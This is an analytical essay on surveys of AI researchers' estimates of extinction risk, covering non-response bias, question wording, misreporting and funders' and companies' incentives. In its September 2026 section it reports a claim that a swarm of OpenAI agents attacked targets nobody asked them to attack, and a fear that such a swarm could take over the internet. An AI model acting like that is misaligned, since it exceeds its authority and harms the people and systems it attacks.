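Besides Dietterich, who read the questions and declined to take part, Scientific American quotes two invited researchers who criticised the 2023 survey. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, objecting that the questions encouraged speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't respond, and said she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who ask her to do more work.

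Of the three, only Dietterich is missing from the results because of his scepticism, and his refusal is a reason to suspect that k is above 1. Van Erven's answers are presumably in the data, and Mitchell would probably have ignored a survey on any topic.

Grace's first reply is that hardly anyone quit during the survey. She argues that if some researchers avoided it because they disliked questions about extinction, we would expect others to quit on reaching those questions, especially as most wouldn't have known they were coming. This is some evidence against a large bias, but a low dropout rate doesn't rule out a larger number of refusals at the start. People who have already spent ten minutes on a survey and expect $50 at the end have a good reason to put up with questions they dislike, as van Erven apparently did, while people who delete the invitation lose only the chance of the $50.

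Her second reply is that few people could have known what the survey was about. In 2022 she varied the logos on the invitation, using those of Oxford, AI Impacts, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or none. The last two institutes were well known for their work on existential risk. Response rates before the reminders were 8% to 9% for every combination of logos she tried. She adds that this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the invitation to get more responses. The similar rates make it unlikely that the logos attracted many worried people, but some people may have recognised the survey itself. Dietterich complained that the questions were slanted "as in previous years", so he evidently knew the earlier rounds, and the 2022 results had been widely reported.

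The third reply is the strongest. ESPAI asked people how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who answered "very little" (e.g. "I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little" (e.g. "It has come up in conversation a few times") also gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment. People who have hardly thought about a subject probably don't fill in a survey out of strong feelings about it. Respondents who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9%, so overrepresenting them would matter somewhat, but the 5% doesn't depend on them.

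Answers to the same question limit how much AI safety specialists could have affected the results. Grace concedes that these specialists were probably more likely to take part, and says that a few people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had given the subject "a great deal" of thought. If all of them gave extinction at least a 10% chance, removing them would lower an observed share of 40% to 33%.

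This doesn't rule out a selection effect unrelated to strong feelings. Some researchers may regard any talk of AI's long-term future as hype and delete an email about "the future of AI progress". Many of them would belong to the group who have thought very little about the subject, so the members of that group who did respond would be more willing than the rest to take such questions seriously. Their median of 5% would then be too high for the group as a whole. The group also leaves out sceptics who, like Dietterich, have thought about the subject and know why they reject it.

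### What the demographic checks cover

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person invited. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for researchers with at least 1,000 citations and 84% for people in Asia. The abstract of the published paper says that most groups responded at similar rates, which understates these differences.

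A gap in response rates distorts the result only if the groups hold different views. Respondents from industry and from academia both gave a median of 5%, so it matters little that industry is underrepresented. Mitchell suspected that junior people would reply more often than senior ones, and the figure for highly cited researchers suggests she was right. But the published paper found that seniority had little effect on how likely respondents thought extremely bad outcomes were.

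Women tended to give less extreme answers, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the two samples. If 20% of women and 42% of men would give extinction at least a 10% chance, then with women responding at 66% of the average rate, the survey would overstate the overall share by less than one percentage point. The gap in responses from Asia probably made the survey understate worry slightly, because respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America.

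These checks make it unlikely that differences in response by age, sex, employer or region produced the result. They can't test whether opinion affected who responded within a group, because the team could look up where a non-respondent worked but not what that person thought about extinction. If working in industry can lower someone's chance of responding by 39%, a k of 1.4 between worried and unworried researchers would not be extraordinary.

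Mitchell's other objection was that the survey left out conferences on AI ethics, such as FAccT and AIES. This is a criticism of the sampling frame, so a perfect response rate wouldn't resolve it. When AI Impacts expanded from two venues to six in 2023, the answers hardly changed, but all six publish mainly technical work. Researchers at the ethics conferences might well have answered differently, though there are far fewer of them than authors at the six venues, so including them would probably not have changed the median much. Their omission matters more to someone who thinks they are better qualified to judge the question.

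### Asking people why they didn't answer

The most direct way to learn about non-respondents is to contact them again. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried this in their 2012–2013 survey of AI experts, which 170 of the 549 people invited (31%) had answered. They worried that people who thought human-level AI was unlikely or a confused idea would not take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research since the 1960s, had refused on those grounds, telling them that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time.

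Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of their groups and pressed them by personal email to reply. Three did, a response rate of 11%, which is well below the original survey's. Three answers are far too few to show whether the non-respondents held different views. People who answer a second request may also differ from those who ignore it. Dreyfus, for example, would have stayed out of the follow-up for the same reason he stayed out of the survey.

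In 2024 AI Impacts tried an easier version, adding a link where people could explain why they didn't want to take part. Twelve of the tens of thousands of people invited used it. Two of them mentioned, among other reasons, worries about the consequences of such research, such as drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Grace thinks that people who refused because of their opinions could make up at most about 10% of non-respondents, and that even this would have only a small effect.

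The arithmetic supports her view of the size of the effect, though it doesn't confirm her figure of 10%. If a tenth of the non-respondents refused because of their views, they would make up 8.5% of everyone invited. Assuming that none of them are concerned and that the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, an observed 40% would correspond to a true share of 37%, and the median would still be 5%. If the proportion were instead two in twelve, as among the people who used the link, the share would be 34% and the median would fall just below 5%. But twelve volunteers are a poor basis for an estimate, and people who wrote that they had no time might have found sixteen minutes if the subject had worried them.

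The payment trial could provide another clue, because payment should attract people with little interest in the subject. If those people are also less worried, the paid group should have given lower estimates than the group that was at first offered nothing. Each group contained only about 1,000 addresses, so a comparison would detect only a large difference. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the answers change, which would be a stronger test.

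This evidence doesn't give a value for k, but it makes some values much more believable than others. For k to be 3, worried researchers would have to be three times as likely as others to respond to an invitation that didn't mention risk, and nobody has identified a mechanism strong enough to cause that. A k of 1.4 would only require a gap like the ones the team found between demographic groups. If k is between two thirds and two, between 25% and 50% of the researchers invited would have given extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10% chance, and the true median could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. ESPAI is good evidence that a substantial minority of AI researchers think the risk is serious, but it can't establish that the typical researcher puts it at 5% rather than 2%.

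Selection could also have affected the UCL survey, which is often used to argue that researchers aren't worried. AI Impacts puts its response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for ESPAI, and says the UCL team doesn't appear to report any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias. The survey found that 3% of respondents name existential risk as their main worry, but on the worst-case bounds the true share among researchers could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%. Anyone who discounts ESPAI for its low response rate has more reason to discount the UCL result.

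More realistic assumptions change the 3% much less. Even if people whose main worry was existential risk had been only a third as likely as others to answer the UCL survey, their true share would be 8.5%, still a small minority. Most of the apparent conflict between the two surveys must therefore come from differences in their questions.

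## How much does the wording of a question change the answer?

Survey researchers measure the effect of wording with a split-ballot test, which gives randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question. Because the groups are random, a large difference in their answers almost certainly comes from the wording. ESPAI included a test of this kind in its questions about extinction.

### Four questions about the end of humanity

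Grace and colleagues asked the 2023 extinction question in three wordings, each given to a randomly chosen group. They also asked about the long-run outcomes of AI that outperforms humans at every task. They report the following answers to these questions.

| What respondents estimated | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
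| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", if such AI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The loss-of-control question got the highest answers, which is odd because the general question also covers extinction caused in other ways, such as AI advances helping a terrorist to design a virus. Extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction through AI advances of any kind. Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but random groups from one population should not differ in this direction. A gap between the means as large as 3.2 percentage points would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, with a median of 5% for the general question and 10% for the loss-of-control question.

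People may have given higher answers to the loss-of-control question because it names a cause, which makes the disaster easier to picture. Some may also have read it as asking how likely extinction would be *if* humans couldn't control AI, which would make a higher answer consistent with their other one. The data can't separate these explanations, but under either one, the gap comes from the question's wording. The gap is also smaller than the medians suggest, since the median doubled but the mean rose by only a fifth.

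The 100-year limit made little difference. Respondents may think that nearly all the danger falls within this century, or they may not have given the limit much thought. A time limit can greatly change the answers of people who do think about it. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger discussed the eight-week project with AI sceptics and concerned experts. The two groups' estimates for 2100 differed by a factor of 250, but when the question covered the next 1,000 years, the sceptics said 30% and the concerned group 40%. That question also counted some outcomes short of extinction, such as AI halving the population and greatly reducing wellbeing, so the longer period doesn't explain all of the convergence.

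The question about "extremely bad" outcomes had the lowest mean, although it should have had one of the highest, because it covers any outcome as bad as extinction and respondents had to assume that the powerful AI would exist. The same people answered the extinction questions, so differences between respondents can't explain the low figure. The answer format probably explains it, since anyone dividing 100% among five outcomes has to consider how much to give the good ones, while people could answer the extinction questions without considering other outcomes.

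### Extinction or disempowerment

Katja Grace explains in the AI Impacts FAQ that her team added disempowerment to cover every scenario that is effectively the end of humanity, not only those in which every human dies. That is a sensible question, but the answers can't show how likely researchers think extinction alone is. Someone who puts extinction at 0.1% and disempowerment at 4.9% will answer 5%, and so will someone who reverses those figures. These two might want quite different precautions. The first might resist handing over governments and armies to AI, while the second might start with the security of biology laboratories.

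Grace concedes that the share for literal extinction may be low. Some respondents mentioned other catastrophes in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those. She also warns that "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment".

The full phrase in the questions is "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the word "similarly" is also ambiguous. Suppose machines run the world forever and keep people healthy and entertained. One researcher may consider that disempowerment as severe as extinction and another may not, so they would give different probabilities even if they expected the same future.

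### From 5% to one in 15 million

ESPAI's four questions all asked for percentages, so comparing them can't show how that format affects the answers. The organisers of the XPT tested this on several hundred members of the public recruited through the survey website Prolific, whom Grace and colleagues describe as college graduates. When asked for percentages, the participants gave a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

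The organisers then gave the same people eight or ten examples of unlikely events with their true probabilities, such as death by lightning at 1 in 300,000, and asked them to answer again, this time in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell 750,000-fold, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for AI extinction fell 600,000-fold, to 1 in 30 million. In a world of eight billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means fewer than 300.

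When Karger's team later removed the rarest events from the list of examples, several participants chose the lowest probability still on it. They may have been treating the list as a scale and picking the bottom to mean "very unlikely" rather than a particular number. People can use percentages in the same loose way. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI extinction and then put the chance at about 15%.

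The experiment changed both the examples and the answer format at once, and readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about which mattered more. One argued that people mostly hear odds used for very rare events, such as winning the lottery, and percentages for events like elections, so the format alone could produce the drop. Another expected the list of rare events to matter more, and proposed asking for odds alongside everyday examples, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five.

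An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect on experts and superforecasters, because most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much weaker effect could be huge. For example, a thousandfold drop would lower the XPT AI experts' 3% median to about 1 in 33,000. As of Karger's 2024 interview, his team had not yet tried the experiment on either group.

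The lower answers aren't necessarily better. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Karger could tell that her answer had improved because there are records of how people die, but nobody can check an estimate of extinction this way.

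Grace doubts that the effect explains ESPAI's 5% median, for four reasons:

- Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001%, and who feels they should enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%.
- Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more. It would be strange if those answers were sincere but hardly anyone really meant 5%.
- As far as she knows, only one experiment has found such a large effect, and it doesn't show that the lower answers are more reliable.
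- Respondents who have thought a lot about advanced AI, and have had more chances to compare it with rare events, give similar or slightly higher estimates.

The point about whole numbers is weaker than it looks, because the Prolific participants' median for extinction from any cause was also 5%, and it still fell sharply. Some of the people who had answered 5% or more almost certainly switched to a tiny number, but there may have been only a few of them. Suppose 48 of 100 people answer 1% and 52 answer 5%. If all 48 and just three of the 52 switch to one in 15 million, the median becomes one in 15 million.

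ESPAI's median could be fragile in the same way. Out of every 100 respondents, about 42 gave "extremely bad" outcomes less than a 5% chance, 20 gave them between 5% and just under 10%, and 38 gave them 10% or more. If all 42 really meant something minuscule, the median would still be 5%, but if nine of the 20 did too, the median would be minuscule. Even then, the mean would fall from 9% to no lower than 6%, because most of it comes from the people with high estimates.

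Grace's point about experience doesn't rule this out, since people who read about AI risk probably see other people's percentages far more often than they see statistics on lightning. Grace and colleagues allow that the effect might apply to their respondents to some extent. It is harder to attribute the 38% who gave at least a 10% chance to this effect than the 5% median, although Khan's optimistic 15% is a reason for some caution about the 38% too.

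### One worry each

The UCL survey didn't ask for probabilities of extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues collected 165,226 author names from AI preprints posted between January 2020 and February 2024. In June and July 2024, they emailed a random 99,516 of these people, sending two reminders and offering no payment. Of these, 7,595 started the survey, 5,318 finished it, and 4,260 were included in the analysis. The team gives a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started. AI Impacts' figure of 4% counts only those in the final data.

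Respondents worked in 92 countries, with a quarter in the United States, and 77% were at universities or research organisations. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, found that researchers thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits. In the later paper, however, 87% said that the benefits outweigh or balance the risks, and only 9% said that the risks are greater.

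The best-known result comes from the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. A researcher drafted categories after reading a tenth of the answers. The team revised the categories and then sorted every answer by hand into up to three of the final 51. The table shows the four most common worries and five that relate to advanced or uncontrolled AI.

| Worry | Share of answers | What the category covers |
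|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | Machines replacing workers |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under human control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
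| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

The 3.4% depends on how finely the team divided the categories. The last five rows add up to 12%, so a single category combining them would rank above malicious use. The true combined share is probably a little lower, because some answers may appear in more than one row. These answers also don't all express worry about extinction. One under "advanced AI" was "I think the most interesting one is AGI." But someone who fears losing control of AI may well be thinking of extinction without using the word. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledged that "the 3% figure doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

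The UCL team did combine categories for misuse, reporting that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Grouping related worries is reasonable, but readers comparing the two figures should know that the 25% covers four categories and the 3.4% covers only one.

Many people also named more than one worry. The shares for all the categories add up to about 137%, so the average answer fell into about 1.4 categories. So even the 3.4% includes some people who listed existential risk among several worries.

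A worry that most researchers share can easily get less than a tenth of the answers when an open question asks each person for one thing. ESPAI gave 1,345 respondents a list of 11 scenarios, and 86% said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. In the UCL survey, which asked an open question, only 8.8% named misinformation. That low share doesn't mean AI researchers are relaxed about it, especially as disinformation was the most common choice when the UCL team gave them a list of possible harms.

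The share of researchers who name extinction as their top worry can also rise without anyone thinking extinction more likely. If governments found a reliable way to stop deepfakes, for example, some researchers who had named misinformation would name extinction instead. People also rank worries by more than probability. They may put a harm first because it is already happening, because it affects people they know, or because they think they can do something about it.

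O'Donovan and colleagues criticise ESPAI for treating researchers as experts who can predict the future, and for excluding other ways of thinking about risk. Their doubt about prediction is fair, given how much the wording can change the numbers. But ESPAI included questions about other risks, such as inequality, authoritarian control and biased systems, and its respondents were very concerned about several of them. The two surveys look much more alike when one compares answers to similar questions.

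### Every task or every occupation

The gap between ESPAI's forecasts for automating every *task* (2047) and every *occupation* (2116) is the clearest evidence that definitions matter. The first date comes from 1,714 people and the second from 774. In both cases, respondents were told to consider what was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. The gap also exceeded 60 years in 2016 and 2022, so it isn't specific to one sample.

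Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between the two estimates, but they point out that the questions differed in more than their definitions. The people who estimated tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people who estimated occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Some may also have thought about when employers would replace people, despite being told not to.

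The question's format changed the forecast dates even when the definition stayed the same. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for AI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching a milestone. The other half estimated the probability of that happening within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away when people estimated years and 34 when they estimated probabilities. The team doesn't know which format is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight.

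These dates also make the 100-year extinction question harder to interpret. The century ends in 2123, so machines would have 76 years to cause a catastrophe if they can replace all human workers by 2047, but only seven if they can't do so until 2116. A respondent's answer should depend heavily on which date they had in mind.

### Predicting what a panel will say

The Forecasting Research Institute misreported one of its own questions in 2025. The first wave of its LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels and outperform any human software engineer. The institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

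But the survey asked experts to forecast a vote, not to give those probabilities. They estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to call progress rapid if it happens and 15% to do so if it doesn't. The expert's average forecast of the vote is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15% = 22.5%, more than twice their probability of rapid progress. Another expert who is certain that progress will be mixed, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid, would give almost the same forecast.

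The institute asked about the vote because it wants to score its forecasters, and it can count votes in 2030, when people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. After readers pointed out the mistake, the institute corrected the report and its announcement within weeks to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The correction can't recover what the experts believed. At least one participant admitted answering with their own probability of rapid progress, and others probably did the same, so the 23% is an average of answers to different questions. The earlier rough estimate of 4% to 8% for LEAP's overall risk of an AI catastrophe used these figures as probabilities, so it needs correcting too. Without reliable odds for the scenarios, we can say only that the overall figure probably lies between the experts' 2% for slow progress and their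 10% for rapid progress.

### Five per cent of what?

In January 2024, Scientific American summed up the headlines about ESPAI as variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity. Such headlines leave out disempowerment and present the median of a wide range of answers as what researchers in general believe.

It is easy to misreport "a median of 5%" as "5% of researchers think AI will wipe out humanity". That mistakes a probability for a share of researchers and turns a possibility into a prediction. It also makes the concern sound like a fringe view held by one researcher in twenty. In the survey, 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance, and one in ten gave them at least a 25% chance.

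Misreading ESPAI's 5% as a share of researchers would make its result seem to agree with the UCL survey, in which 3% named existential risk as their main worry.

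## Who gains when experts appear to agree, or to disagree?

Most people who misreport survey results are careless or in a hurry, but some people gain when the public misjudges how far experts agree. A few industries have worked for decades to mislead the public about this. AI companies, their investors, their critics and the charities that fund research on AI risk all have a stake in what people believe about the risk of extinction.

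### Doubt as a product

*The science of spin* defines manufactured doubt as deliberate misrepresentation of knowable facts to promote an agenda, often for the benefit of an industry. Its examples include asbestos companies, opioid makers and America's National Football League, but the tobacco industry supplied the model. In 1950 researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1954 the heads of the biggest American cigarette companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it.

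SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* quotes a 1969 plan from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to put defensive text in cigarette advertisements. The plan included the line "Doubt is our product" and described doubt as the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. SourceWatch also quotes a 1972 memo in which Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, described a "holding strategy" that had lasted nearly twenty years. Panzer wrote that the industry had created doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it".

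The companies began by paying for research. Some of it was sound work on other causes of disease, and some was what *Social Studies of Science and denialism* calls pseudo-studies, designed to contradict the evidence on smoking. They also recruited scientists with impressive credentials. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how Frederick Seitz directed a programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds that gave out $45 million for biomedical research between 1979 and 1985. Seitz, who later wrote the cover letter for the Oregon Petition, and a few other physicists went on to dispute climate science, though they had done little or no research on it. Finally, the industry pressed editors and broadcasters to give its side equal space.

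A company can make experts look divided without anyone lying or changing their mind. Suppose 970 of 1,000 specialists accept a finding and 30 sincerely doubt it. The company finds ten of the doubters, pays for their research and gives their phone numbers to reporters. If every story then quotes one scientist on each side, readers will think the field is evenly split.

The tobacco companies changed their story when their interests changed. By 2007 they faced lawsuits from smokers with lung cancer. In Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), the historian Robert Proctor says the companies were now arguing that everybody had always known smoking was harmful, so smokers had only themselves to blame.

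### A memo about consensus

The Republican pollster Frank Luntz applied the same idea to climate change in a memo that became public in the early 2000s. He warned that voters would change their views on global warming if they believed the science was settled, and advised politicians to keep the lack of certainty "a primary issue in the debate".

In *Frank Luntz*, a Frontline interview from November 2006, Luntz defended himself. He confirmed that he wrote the key paragraph, but said that most of the work dated from the late 1990s, when the science was uncertain, and that he would not include the paragraph today. But *USA*, a Guardian report reposted by CorpWatch, quotes another line from the memo, in which Luntz wrote that the debate was "closing [against us] but not yet closed". An adviser only describing honest uncertainty would have no reason to mention a closing "window of opportunity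 to challenge the science".

During the interview, the journalist began to say that a "majority" of scientists accepted global warming, then switched to "consensus". Luntz pointed out that a majority could be 51% and asked, "Which scientists? Which science?" Those questions are worth asking about any claim of expert agreement, including claims about AI. Luntz then said that the next day he would tell about 25 members of Congress to stop saying "majority" and start saying "consensus", because it would build public faith in them.

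### One scientist from each side

For *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff examined a random sample of 636 articles on global warming, published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. In 53%, journalists gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural changes explain it. Another 35% presented both views but stressed the human contribution. About 6% covered only the human contribution, and about 6% stressed doubts about it. None of the 928 papers that Oreskes examined from nearly the same period rejected the human contribution.

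The study doesn't show that industry campaigns caused this coverage. Non-specialist reporters have long protected themselves by quoting both sides, so a campaigner only needs to make a second side easy to reach. The habit can also fade. Maxwell Boykoff repeated the analysis for later years and found that by 2005 American newspapers no longer diverged much from the scientific consensus.

A one-against-one debate about AI extinction would mislead people in a different way, because there is no 97% majority to hide. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun considers it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". A producer who invited those two would correctly show that experts disagree but leave out the wide range of views in between that ESPAI found.

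### What AI companies gain from each answer

An AI company may gain from playing down the danger of AI, because frightened voters demand regulation. Cigarette makers in the 1960s had a similar incentive, since they could only lose if the public believed the warnings. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, examined this possibility for AI in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018). He found that scepticism about superintelligence was mostly honest intellectual debate at the time, though some of it might already be political. But he thought large companies could come to have a strong profit motive to promote it, and that they would probably succeed because the subject is inherently uncertain and there are many sincere sceptics. A company could publicise the views of those sceptics without paying anyone to hold them.

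Investors have since spent heavily against regulation, though mostly without disputing the risk. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political network with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on AI safety. Its arguments are mainly about innovation, jobs and competition with China. Someone could accept every probability in ESPAI and still agree with them, so this is ordinary lobbying rather than manufactured doubt. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

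Companies that sell to AI developers have a more obvious interest. Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train advanced AI, and sells fewer if its customers slow down. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes "Run as fast as you can" as the Nvidia chief executive's advice on the pace of development.

An AI company may also gain from stressing the danger. Calling its product dangerous makes the product seem powerful, which may attract buyers, and a company that warns early may get a say in the rules officials write. Those rules can then hurt its rivals more. If safety testing costs every developer $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. The economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between people who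 support a rule out of conviction and people who profit from it. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they believed drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they sold alcohol illegally. Whether a company profits from warnings about AI has no bearing on whether those warnings are correct.

Employees' shares can also give them a reason either to exaggerate the risk or to play it down, and knowing that a researcher holds shares isn't enough to tell which to expect. Suppose investors think a company is worth $100 billion if it can carry on and $50 billion if a government imposes a long pause, and they put the chance of a pause at 10%. The company is then worth $95 billion. Its researchers now warn about extinction, and investors decide that the technology is more powerful than they thought and raise both values by 5%. If the warnings also raise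 the chance of a pause to 15%, the company is worth about $97 billion and the staff have gained. If they raise it to 25%, the company is worth about $92 billion and the staff have lost money.

### Funders and academics

Some researchers suspect that ESPAI's funding influenced its questions. Scientific American reports that AI Impacts received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which both promote effective altruism, and that some backers of the movement had previously supported campaigns on existential risk from AI. Dietterich objected that several questions required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts.

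In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money went to the respondents, to reduce non-response bias. She finds it implausible that anyone would spend $100,000 on removing one bias and then introduce another out of obligation to the donor.

Those are good answers to the charge that donors bought a result. But donors can also influence what the public hears by choosing which questions to fund. If money is easy to find for surveys about extinction and scarce for surveys about discrimination, the public will read more about extinction, even if every survey is honest. The tobacco industry used the same effect when it paid for sound research on other causes of disease. If funding was easy to find, as Grace says, deliberate slanting is less likely but this kind of imbalance is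 more likely.

Donors who worry about AI have also paid for research whose results don't support their concerns. Open Philanthropy funded the XPT, whose superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Sceptics now quote that number more than almost any other.

Academics compete for grants and attention too. A professor who warns about extinction may get invitations, students and money from safety charities, but at some universities may lose the respect of colleagues. Researchers who study bias, privacy or labour rights compete for political attention with those who study extinction risk. Van Erven called the "vague, hyped-up notions" in ESPAI a smokescreen hiding more urgent problems. He may be right, but researchers who work on those problems gain if people believe him. Dietterich proposed more funding for research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit,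 which would help academics whatever the research found.

### September 2026

All these suspicions surfaced within a week in September 2026. On the 8th Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that sceptics regard such warnings as a way to make AI products seem all-powerful. Coxon had anticipated this criticism and denied that the fears were a "marketing stunt".

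Several researchers backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, said Coxon's view was common among her peers. Drake Thomas, another colleague, wrote that they were "actually just fucking scared".

Company leaders then joined in. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress in AI capabilities. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating standards and limits among democracies, and seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. His most concrete fear, a catastrophe but far short of extinction, was that within 6 to 12 months such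 a swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, records how quickly the others agreed. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Sam Altman followed at lunchtime, and by evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called the direction correct. Berkowitz adds that Musk had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. In fact, Musk signed the pause letter of March 2023 and announced his own AI company four months later.

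David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that the calls for a slowdown were "just another bid for regulatory capture" (an industry's attempt to control its own regulators) or an election-season trick. According to TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*, President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for growing opposition to AI, and Beijing called the proposals fearmongering from a Cold War playbook.

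EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) gives the fullest version of the charge, asking whether the pause was a "strategic retreat". A voluntary slowdown could prevent harsher laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders' proposed ban on superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up. AI companies could use the time to earn back what they had spent, and a pause would give them an excuse if their models had stopped improving.

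The last of these explanations has become less plausible, because a company whose models are improving quickly doesn't need an excuse for a plateau. In November the evaluation group METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The other explanations are harder to test, because they describe real benefits that a sincere company would also receive.

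Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei means what he says but objects that every part of the plan suits Anthropic. The company would like the government to require testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. If Anthropic's donors and investors pay them as much as its staff earn, they depend on the people they are meant to check, and if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs there. This is a strong argument about who should write the rules, but it doesn't bear on how dangerous AI is, and Karpf doesn't claim that it does.

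### Nine alarmed experts

Two days after Coxon resigned, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) presented nine AI experts, described in the headline as warning that AI "Could Kill Us All Very Soon". Such a list can't show how common the view is, because its compilers looked for people who held it. Anthropic and OpenAI alone have about 16,000 staff on LinkedIn. If only one in a thousand were alarmed enough to post about it, a reporter would still have 16 people to choose from. A reporter could have found nine calm experts just as easily.

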